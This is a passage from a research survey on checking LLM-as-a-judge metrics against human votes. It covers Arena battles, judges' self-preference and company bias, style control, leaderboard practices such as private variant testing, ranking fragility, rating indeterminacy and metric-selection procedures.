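The judges may share a bias, but voter noise alone could also produce this pattern. Suppose 75% of people prefer the better response in every battle, and three perfect judges always pick it. All three will then disagree with the voter in 25% of battles. If their disagreements with the voter were independent, all three would disagree in only 1.6% of battles.

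Each Arena battle has only one vote, so the data can't separate these explanations. Two later checks suggest that noise explains a large part of the result. All three judges disagreed with voters less often when the two systems were further apart, and all three reached the same wrong conclusion about only one of the 23 pairs of systems. Han and Kim therefore avoid calling the result evidence of shared judge error.

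On 30 September, Arena (2026) published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, an analysis of the same problem. As Han and Kim summarize it, Arena had 12 models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all 12 chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Unanimous verdicts should come from the clearest battles, so 60.6% agreement with human votes is surprisingly low. If the judges always chose what most people would choose, about 39% of voters would be in the minority even on these battles. If voters are less divided than that, the judges must share some preferences that people don't have. Collecting several human votes on each of these battles would show which explanation is right.

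### Judges' preference for their own responses

A model that judges battles may also have written some of the responses. According to Arena, judges picked their own responses 70% more often than human voters picked them. This is a relative increase, so a judge whose responses won 40% of human votes would pick them 68% of the time. Most of the judges also favoured responses from related models made by the same company.

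Comparing a judge with human voters matters because a strong model may score its own responses highly when they are in fact better. Chen, Wang and colleagues point this out in *Beyond the Surface*. They use separate "gold" judgements to measure actual quality, and count as self-preference only the amount by which a model's scores for its own responses exceed those judgements. Arena's votes serve a similar purpose, but they measure what people like.

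Language models may favor their own writing because they recognize it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other models' and people's with some success. When they fine-tuned models to change this ability, self-preference rose in proportion to it.

The preference can also extend to models trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) found that judges favoured student models whose training data came from a model related to the judge. This bias is harder to detect because the student may come from another company and have an unrelated name. Excluding a judge's own responses from a test would not remove it.

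Han and Kim measured company preference on their 4,000 battles. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each judge favoured a company's systems than voters did. The columns give the places voters assigned to those systems.

| Judge | Google (1st and 4th) | OpenAI (2nd and 3rd) | Anthropic (7th to 9th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | +10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | +7.2 |
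| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −10.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −11.0 |

Opus and Sonnet both favoured Anthropic's systems and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, although voters ranked it seventh. Luna also strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, but self-preference can't be the reason because Luna comes from OpenAI. Haiku, which is Anthropic's own model, disfavoured the company's systems.

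Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google is harder to interpret because voters also ranked Google's systems highly. Flash-Lite may just exaggerate the differences between systems. Haiku comes from a different company but has almost the same pattern, which suggests that much of it is exaggeration. Exaggeration would also explain why these two judges have the highest tau despite deviating from voters by more than ten points on some companies' systems. Their errors mostly widened existing gaps, while Opus and Sonnet changed the order by favouring systems at the bottom of the human ranking.

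An evaluator can avoid direct self-preference by leaving out battles that include a system from the judge's own company. With Han and Kim's nine systems, this would have removed 31% to 63% of the battles, depending on the judge.

### Voters and judges reading data analyses

Sun and colleagues tested three language-model judges on 500 DSArena battles. Each judge matched 66% to 67% of the human votes, but the judges' rank correlations with the human ranking were only 0.455 to 0.643. DSArena's users had supplied the data themselves, so they were choosing between two answers to their own question.

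Sun and colleagues compared how often voters and judges chose the analysis that had more of a given feature or finished faster. The judges' figures are averages over the three judges.

| Analysis chosen | Voters | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Finished faster | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |

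Compared with the judges, voters gave more weight to what they could see in the report and less to the work behind it. The two groups were within three points of each other on word count and number of tables, so voters weren't simply choosing longer reports. In a separate analysis of all 2,038 votes that held the systems and the other features constant, more figures, more tables and longer running time still predicted a vote, but more words didn't.

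The judges' explanations focused on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. In one battle about survival data, the user preferred the report with better charts. All three judges chose the other report, and two gave as reasons that it handled incomplete observations properly and didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

In 37 battles, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Voters chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these battles, while the judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. These results are not enough to conclude that voters prefer attractive charts to sound analysis, because the judges decided which report was more correct, and with 37 battles the voters' 40.5% has a margin of error of about 16 points. Having statisticians mark the reports independently would be a better test. Voters'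 stated reasons suggest that they did care about accuracy. They gave "more accurate" as a reason in 48.5% of the battles with recorded reasons, second only to "more complete" at 60.9%.

The rank correlations are also uncertain. With 12 systems, a correlation of 0.643 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.89, and 0.455 has an interval of about −0.16 to 0.82. Each system appears in only about 83 of the 500 battles, so the human ranking used as the standard is itself imprecise.

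### Marketing ideas with no clear winner

In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people who work in advertising and marketing to compare short texts by 16 models. The texts were insights about a brand's customers, campaign ideas and deliberately wild ideas. The participants compared 11,012 pairs without seeing the models' names. Three language models then judged the same pairs in both orders, each with three different prompts.

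Across the 27 combinations of judge, prompt and kind of text, the Spearman correlations between the judges' and the human rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. Only five exceeded 0.50, roughly the level needed for statistical significance with 16 systems. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on wild ideas, with correlations of about 0.6 under all three prompts. GPT-4o's correlation on insights rose from 0.17 to 0.52 when Bhat and colleagues changed its prompt.

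They conclude that evaluators shouldn't use such judges to select or rank models. The data are too weak for such a firm conclusion, because the models are so close together in the human ranking. The model with the highest Bradley–Terry strength would beat the one with the lowest in only about 61% of comparisons. Within one kind of text, the best and worst models rarely differed in strength by more than 0.3.

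Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 460 comparisons per kind of text, and its estimated strength would have a standard error of about 0.09. Sixteen equally good models would typically show a gap of about 0.33 between the highest and lowest estimates. Even an ideal judge might correlate poorly with such a noisy human ranking. Still, the study shows that people in the industry had no strong overall favourite, so choosing a model by its average creativity score would have helped a user little.

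### A simple model that matches the judges

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, combined existing data sets into 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. They tested whether a simple statistical model could predict these preferences as well as a language model judge. The model uses nine scores for each answer, including coherence, completeness, grammar and factuality. It multiplies the difference between the two answers on each score by a weight, then adds the results to get the odds that people preferred the first answer.

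| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told the nine criteria | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| Weighted sum of nine scores | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |

The paper describes the test set as 15% of 5,074 pairs, or about 760, but elsewhere gives its size as 1,416. At either size, a gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

The weighted sum is easier to understand than a judge's verdict because anyone can look up the weights. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. The result suggests that asking a model for several separate scores and combining them can predict preferences about as well as asking it for an overall verdict. It doesn't show that an evaluator can do without language models, because they supplied both of these scores and several others.

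Most of these preferences also differ from Arena votes, because about 70% of the pairs used for training and testing come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody compared the two answers directly. The data set counts one answer as preferred if it was posted later than another but still received a higher score. This is reasonable evidence, since the later answer had less time to collect votes, but it could also have scored higher because it was a joke or had a popular author. The highest possible accuracy is unknown, so all five methods may be close to it, or all may be missing the same things.

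The test covers only single pairs of answers, so it doesn't show how well the weighted sum or the judges would rank systems.

### Votes that nobody can judge again

Researchers can test a metric on past votes only if the records are complete. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) tried to validate a metric for stiff, repetitive writing, often called AI slop. The metric counts surface features, such as excess length, stock phrases and openings that a model repeats across its answers, without using a judge. They compared its ranking of 18 models with one from a website where visitors picked the sloppier of two texts.

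The Spearman correlation between the metric's scores and the site's ratings was −0.07, with a 95% interval of −0.52 to 0.41. A good metric would have shown a clearly negative correlation, because higher scores on the metric mean more slop and higher ratings on the site mean less. Because the interval is so wide, the result is very weak evidence against the metric.

The vote records are too incomplete for a better test. Each model wrote up to ten texts for each task, and the records of older votes don't show which of them the visitor saw, so nobody can now give those texts to a judge or check whether visitors noticed the features that the metric counts. The site also reports 1,587 votes, which should add up to 3,174 appearances by the models, but the counts for individual models add up to 2,914. Roongta and colleagues couldn't explain the difference because the full vote log is unpublished.

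The site also uses Elo ratings that change after every vote. A win against an equal opponent adds 16 points however many votes came before, so the ratings never stop fluctuating at random. When Roongta and colleagues simulated 18 equally good models, 90% of a model's ratings fell between 1424 and 1577. Fifteen of the 18 real ratings were in that range. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once would fix this, but collecting more votes would not. Roongta and colleagues estimate that about 4,500 balanced votes, each linked to the exact texts, would give a standard error of about 16 points.

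### Why the results differ

The rank correlations in these studies range from almost zero to nearly perfect. Three of the studies ranked systems by both language model judgments and human votes on the same comparisons. These three differ in how many votes each system had and how far apart the systems were.

| Study | Comparisons per system in each ranking | Differences between systems | Spearman correlation |
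|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Kim | about 890 | Voters split 60–40 or wider on 23 of 33 pairs | 0.22 to 0.97 |
| DSArena | about 83 | Top system won 88.5% of its battles | 0.46 to 0.64 |
| Creativity Benchmark | about 460 | Top system beats bottom system 61% of the time | 0.04 to 0.63 |

DSArena's judges matched nearly as large a share of votes as Haiku and Flash-Lite did on Arena's battles, but their rank correlations were much lower. Some of that difference is probably because DSArena had a tenth as many battles per system. The Creativity Benchmark had more comparisons, but its systems were so similar that it would have needed far more.

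The item-level figures depend on how ties are counted. In Han and Kim's study, Flash-Lite matched about 60% of votes if its ties count as wrong, 67% if they count as half right and 70% if they are left out. The 66% to 67% on DSArena, where voters had to pick a winner, is within that range, so these numbers don't show whether judges predict votes better on chat or on data analysis.

Agreement also depends on the task, but these studies can't isolate its effect. GPT-5.6 Luna matched 66% of votes on data analyses, while GPT-6 Luna matched about 54% on Arena chats. The model version, its reasoning setting and the systems being compared also differed.

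A judge's bias towards certain systems may also raise or lower its agreement with voters, depending on where voters rank those systems. On Han and Kim's battles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured Anthropic's systems, which voters ranked last, and this lowered its agreement with voters. On DSArena, voters ranked an Anthropic system first and two others in the top six, so the same preference would have raised Sonnet's rank correlation, which was the highest of the three judges. Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems, so it may not rank first among the judges where voters prefer other companies' systems.

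## How reliable human votes are as the standard

Agreement measures count every difference between a judge and a voter as the judge's error. But voters disagree with one another, react to layout as well as content, and often can't tell whether a response is true. The voting site's choice of systems and statistical model also affects the result. Some of these problems mainly distort the ranking of systems, while others lead evaluators to choose the wrong metric.

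### How often people agree

Chiang and colleagues tested Arena's early votes by having graduate students judge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker systems. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with a student in 72% to 83% of the battles, while two students agreed with each other in 79% of the battles against one opponent and 90% against the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking a factual error.

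These rates are less impressive than they look because the battles were one-sided. Voters chose GPT-4 Turbo about four times in five, and two people who chose it that often at random would agree 68% of the time. Agreement is probably lower on battles between today's leading systems, which are closer in strength. Nobody can measure that agreement from Arena's text battles because each has only one vote. When Arena opened its video leaderboards in 2025, several people could vote on the same pair of videos, but Arena now accepts votes only from the person who wrote the prompt.

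Random disagreement between voters does limited harm, because it doesn't favour any one metric and more votes can reduce its effect on the ranking of systems. Disagreement between groups of voters is more serious. Suppose programmers prefer system P to system Q by 70 to 30, and other people prefer Q by 60 to 40. If half the voters are programmers, P wins 55% of the votes. If only a quarter are, P wins 47.5% and ranks below Q. The best metric may change as well, since a judge whose choices are similar to programmers' will match more votes when half the voters are programmers.

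Arena's voters aren't a random sample of the people who use language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes them as leaning towards developers, and notes that one sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix also changes over time, with prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Since November 2025, Arena has published separate leaderboards for expert-level prompts, which are 5.5% of the total, and for eight occupational fields. An evaluator can therefore choose votes that are closer to the intended use, but will have fewer of them.

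### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, the group that ran Arena introduced style control, which estimates how systems would rank if their responses had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the response and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For a battle between A and B,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_A − b_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

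Each z is the difference between the two responses in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. z is calculated as (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), where f_A and f_B are the feature's values in the two responses, and then rescaled so that the coefficients can be compared. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before rescaling, a gap of 20 words gives 0.33 when the responses have 40 and 20 words, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The program estimates the systems' strengths and the style coefficients together, then ranks the systems by strength alone.

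| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 rating points, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50% to 56%. The same difference in lists adds about 5 points. Lists seem more important when length isn't in the model, presumably because long responses contain more of them.

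When the ranking controlled for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, while the top system stayed first.

Tone affects votes too. In a later analysis, Arena had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses won 64% of battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask the system to insult them and prefer harsh insults to mild ones.

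These win rates don't isolate the effect of tone, because better systems may also write more cheerful responses. Arena therefore added tone and the number of emojis to the regression, and positive responses still had an advantage. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

### Is style a bias or part of what people want?

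Style looks like a bias when voters rely on it instead of checking the answer. Most voters won't verify a page of tax advice, so they may take length and confident headings as signs of expertise. Developers can then raise a system's score by adding both, without making the advice more useful.

But style is often part of a response's quality. Numbered steps are easier to follow while repairing a boiler, and a person who has just lost a job may want a warm reply. Length can also come from something valuable, such as step-by-step reasoning, which LMSYS notes may make a response both longer and more accurate. The regression used for style control can't distinguish such reasoning from padding, so it may penalize a system for explaining itself. LMSYS planned randomized trials to measure the effect of style directly. The obvious design would be to show voters the same content in different lengths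 and layouts.

Which ranking is better depends on how people will use the system. A company that can instruct a model to be brief and leave out headings should care more about the style-controlled ranking, because style is easy to change with a prompt. Someone who will use the system without changing its default style may be better served by the ranking based on raw votes.

Controlling for style can also change which metric appears best. In the Arena-Hard study, length-controlled AlpacaEval agreed more closely than MT-Bench with the ranking from all English votes, but less closely with the style-controlled ranking from hard prompts. Some of that reversal may come from the difference in prompts. Evaluators should decide whether to control for style before they see which metric agrees best with the votes.

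The right features to control for may differ between tasks and sites. Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Slow loading may matter a lot to users, but it depends partly on the server and is weak evidence of the text's quality.

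### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of how Arena treats different developers, examined about two million battles and 243 systems. Many of its researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Arena for letting developers test several unreleased variants and publish only the best result. It reports 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Picking the highest score inflates it because the top result is likely to have benefited from chance. The same bias makes the best of many metrics look better than it is.

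The size of this effect is disputed. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers chose the spread between the variants arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

Separating luck from real differences between the variants helps explain the disagreement. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a system's score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 22 points too high on average, or about 13 with 3,000 votes each. Arena's figure is a reasonable estimate of this luck. Larger gains require real differences in how much voters like the variants. Arena considers it useful to help developers find their best model. But a developer with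 one entry can't choose among variants this way, and the variant that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes.

Even 11 points is more than the seven that separated Arena's top two systems in November 2026.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other systems between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, which is true, and the gap is no larger than chance would produce. But a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from chance, by roughly 6 points on average with two copies and margins of error of about 20 points. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, which suggests a real difference as well as luck.

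### Unequal sampling and access to data

Arena also showed some developers' systems much more often than others. On their busiest days, a single system from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Under the Bradley–Terry model, extra battles make a system's score more precise but don't raise it. They also give its developer more prompts to learn from, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

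To test how useful such data are, they fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures, using the same total amount of training for each. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't measure the gain on the real leaderboard. The researchers see a risk of overfitting to Arena, which is plausible because 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. However, a model trained on people's questions may also become more helpful to people who ask similar ones, and MMLU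 wouldn't measure that improvement.

Arena also disputed the paper's figures on open models. It put their share at 40.9% and said the paper had put it at 8.8%. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with only open weights, for a total of 38.6%.

The researchers found that 205 of the 243 systems had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort a ranking when the prompts change. In a simulation with four systems and two kinds of task, one system left halfway through, just as the second task became more common. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four systems stayed, because the retired system's results did not reflect the new mix of tasks.

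These problems mainly affect the ranking of systems. They also affect the ranking of metrics if the evaluator uses Arena's published scores as the standard, because an accurate metric will then disagree with an inflated score. Comparing a metric with individual votes avoids the inflation, but the votes will still disproportionately involve the systems that Arena showed most.

### What Arena changed

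Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. It already gave less weight to battles between systems that appear often, and it refined that weighting in July 2025. Since September 2025, if a system took part in anonymous tests before release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the calculation, an equal number of new ones will only halve the inflation from luck.

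Arena now publishes a list of retired systems. But its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant early. The researchers had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

In April 2025, Meta's high position on Arena belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the Llama 4 model Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized this version for human preference. Arena added the public version and released more than 2,000 battles for people to inspect. Its policy now requires developers who want a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

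### Removing a few votes

First place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they used an approximation:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take two systems that are close in the ranking, and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
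3. Remove the votes that contribute most to the leader's advantage.
4. Fit the model again to check that the order really changes.

The last step means that every reversal they report is real, though the method may miss smaller sets.

| Data | Judged by | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, text | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
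| Arena, images | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Arena, search | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

GPT-4-1106-preview had surprisingly lost both of the text votes, one to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and the other to a system ranked 45th. Removing those two votes moved it above GPT-4-0125-preview in the ranking.

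The result is less alarming than it sounds, because two votes can reverse only a tiny lead. If the other systems' strengths stay fixed, removing a defeat raises a system's strength by about

p / Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

where p is the win probability the model gave it in the removed battle, and the sum covers all its battles. Suppose a system has 5,000 battles and the sum is 1,000. Removing a defeat in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.17 rating points, so removing two adds 0.33. The margin of error on its score is about 11 points. The two GPT-4 versions must therefore have been practically tied.

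Larger leads are harder, but not impossible, to reverse. In the same example, reversing an 11-point lead would take about 65 such defeats, or 1.3% of the system's votes. Collecting more votes wouldn't raise that percentage, because the sum grows with the number of battles.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust than Arena because it has expert raters and carefully written questions. Expert raters can't fully explain the difference, because MT-Bench was also much more robust when language models judged both. Another possible explanation is that MT-Bench has only six systems, so its top two may be further apart. Rankings based on objective results can also change when a few results are removed, as when dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

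This fragility affects the ranking of systems much more than the ranking of metrics. If two adjacent systems in a ranking of 20 swap places, a metric's Kendall's tau changes by only about 0.01.

Careless or dishonest votes are a more practical threat. Huang and colleagues cite one experiment where replacing 10% of votes with random choices moved two systems by up to five places, and another where a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Arena has filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns since September 2025. It also discards votes on prompts that try to reveal a system's identity and limits how often the same prompt counts, which removes about 10% of votes.

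### Different rankings from the same votes

The choice of ranking method can also change the order of the systems. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, applied Bradley–Terry, Elo, Glicko and a Markov chain method to 244,978 Arena battles between 57 systems. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method uses a random walk between systems, where each step usually goes to the winner of a randomly chosen battle, and ranks systems by how often the walk visits them.

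Daynauth and colleagues checked how often each method ranked three systems A, B, C when A usually beat B and B usually beat C. They then fitted the methods to 75% of the data, predicted the remaining results, and scored the predictions by F1, which is 1 when they are perfect.

| Method | Groups of three in the right order | F1 on new results | Spearman correlation with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
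| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Elo predicted new results best, although Bradley–Terry was better at preserving the order. The F1 scores are surprisingly high for individual votes, so they may instead describe the overall result for each pair of systems. Elo's results also varied most with its settings, so its lead in prediction is not a strong reason to return to it.

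The methods differed much less on a second data set, where 11 systems each had 501 to 529 battles. The four rankings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with each other, and the F1 scores were almost identical. On Arena, systems had anywhere from 954 to 30,416 battles each. The ranking method therefore matters most when some systems appear far more often than others.

This is mainly a problem for the ranking of systems, but it can also make metrics look worse than they are. If an evaluator ranked systems from these Arena votes with Elo and from a judge's verdicts with Bradley–Terry, even a judge that copied every vote would have a correlation of only 0.94 with the human ranking. Using the same method for both rankings avoids this.

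### When several ratings are reasonable

A rater sometimes considers two ratings of the same text equally justified. A sarcastic comment, for example, may be toxic or harmless depending on who wrote it to whom. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing raters to choose one answer in such cases can lead an evaluator to select the wrong LLM judge.

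Suppose 100 comments include 20 that are clearly toxic, 50 that are clearly harmless and 30 that could be either. Human raters who must choose one label call all 30 harmless. Judge 1 matches all 100 human labels. Judge 2 calls the 30 toxic and mislabels 5 of the clear comments, so it matches only 65. But if a moderator wants to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic, Judge 2 makes the right decision on 95 comments and Judge 1 on only 70.

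When raters must choose one answer, their votes don't show whether they also found the other reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it harmless. If each rater finds only one answer reasonable, then 40% consider "toxic" reasonable. But the votes would be the same if 80% found both answers reasonable and half of those chose "toxic", while the other 20% found only "harmless" reasonable. In that case, 80% consider "toxic" reasonable.

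Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. The evaluator calculates the share of raters who selected each answer, then runs the judge repeatedly and calculates the share of runs that selected each answer. The average squared difference between the two sets of shares measures disagreement, and the best judge is the one with the smallest difference.

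Guerdan and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge for filtering comments but ranked seventh by forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choices, although its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the final version of the paper, which tests nine judges, they report that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

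"Truly" depends on an assumption here. The existing data sets had only forced human choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled the missing answers. They used a parameter β, the probability that a rater who chose "harmless" would also have accepted "toxic":

share accepting "toxic" = share choosing "toxic" + β × share choosing "harmless"

If 40% of raters chose "toxic" and 30% of the rest would also accept that label (β = 0.3), then 58% would accept it. A moderator who removes comments that at least half of people consider toxic would remove this one, although the forced choices suggest keeping it. The researchers tried a range of values for β, based on how the language models behaved. Their results show that forced choices can select the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

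Asking raters for every reasonable answer takes more thought, so each rating may cost more. A cheaper option is to collect both kinds of answer on a small sample, estimate β from it and apply that estimate to the rest. In the experiments, estimating β from 100 items worked almost as well as knowing it exactly. The simplest solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. For battles, a clearly defined tie option can serve the same purpose.

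Indeterminacy mainly affects the ranking of metrics. It can also change the ranking of systems if one of them produces more ambiguous responses than another, because the result then depends on how people vote when they are unsure.

### Preference and correctness

Even careful voters who agree with one another may prefer a false response. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), people and language models rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The study then replaced the overall judgement with separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but not those of crowd workers. Asking voters to pay attention to accuracy may not help if they don't know the facts.

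The judge that best predicts human votes can still be poor at identifying correct responses. Suppose 100 battles each have one correct response, and voters choose it in 70. Judge 1 agrees with the voters 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, so it picks the correct response in only 66 battles. Judge 2 picks the correct response in 90 battles but agrees with the voters in at most 80.

| | Votes matched | Correct responses picked |
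|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90 | 66 |
| Judge 2 | 66 | 90 |

Choosing by agreement with votes would select Judge 1, but Judge 2 is much better for finding the system that gives the most correct answers. The ranking of systems can also change, because a system that is often wrong but pleasant to read will do better in votes than in a test of accuracy.

Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. The judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety. They may still match many human votes if voters have similar priorities.

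In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025), people labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect, and language models then judged the same responses. The models were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer themselves, which high average agreement with the human labels could hide. They judged much better when given a correct answer written by a person. With these answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the human labels more than GPT-4o did when given model-written answers. For questions with a checkable answer, an evaluator may therefore gain more from paying experts to write reference answers than from collecting more votes.

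## Tests of selected metrics on new data and later decisions

The metric that agrees best with one set of human labels may not agree with the next set, and decisions based on it may turn out badly. Evaluators can check its agreement on labels they kept out of the selection. Checking the decisions requires an experiment in which someone acts on the metric's choices and then measures the outcome.

### The selection procedure

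1. Split the human labels into three parts, for training, validation and testing.
2. Run every candidate metric on the responses in the training part.
3. Pick the metric with the highest agreement there, or fit a formula that combines several metrics into one score.
4. Use the validation part to settle everything else, such as the judge's prompt, the tie threshold or the number of metrics to combine.
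5. Run the final metric on the test part and report its agreement.

The last step works only once. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt after a poor result and tests again on the same data, they are using the test data to choose the metric and need new labels for a fair test.

Evaluators can hold out different things, and each choice reveals different problems.

| Held out for the test | Still shared with the selection data | Problem the test can reveal |
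|---|---|---|
| Random responses | Prompts, systems, period | The metric won by luck |
| All responses to some prompts | Systems, period | The metric works only on some topics |
| All responses from some systems | Prompts, period | The metric suits only the old systems |
| Everything after a certain date | Possibly nothing | Users, prompts or systems have changed |

Holding out random responses is the weakest test. If people rated 12 summaries of each article and the evaluator sets aside three for testing, a trained metric can do well by learning which articles tend to get poor summaries. Holding out whole articles prevents this.

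Testing a judge on new prompts doesn't expose a bias towards particular systems if the same systems answer them. Suppose a judge overrates system C, and voters happen to like C too. The bias raises the judge's agreement with voters on both the old and new prompts, because C answered both. It lowers agreement when the judge scores a new system that writes like C but that voters dislike.

Holding out systems leaves few comparisons. With 12 systems, setting three aside leaves 36 pairs for selecting a metric, 27 pairs of an old and a new system, and only 3 pairs of new systems. The mixed pairs most closely resemble a developer's comparison of a new model with known rivals. Repeating the split with different systems set aside makes better use of the data.

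A split by date is the most realistic but also the hardest to interpret, because several things change at once. It also can't show the effects of future changes. No split of the 2021 translation data could have predicted COMET's later decline, because the systems trained with metrics like COMET didn't exist yet.

### AutoMetrics

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the procedure for teams with a new product and fewer than 100 human labels. These labels are often just a thumbs up or down, so the program also has to infer what users care about.

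The program first generates new metrics. A language model compares outputs that people rated high and low and proposes criteria that separate them. By default, the program builds 17 judges. Ten score a single criterion each, five use a rubric that describes every score from 1 to 5, one uses examples with human ratings, and one uses a prompt rewritten by an optimization program. For product descriptions, the criteria included correct formatting, a strong call to action and good use of customer reviews.

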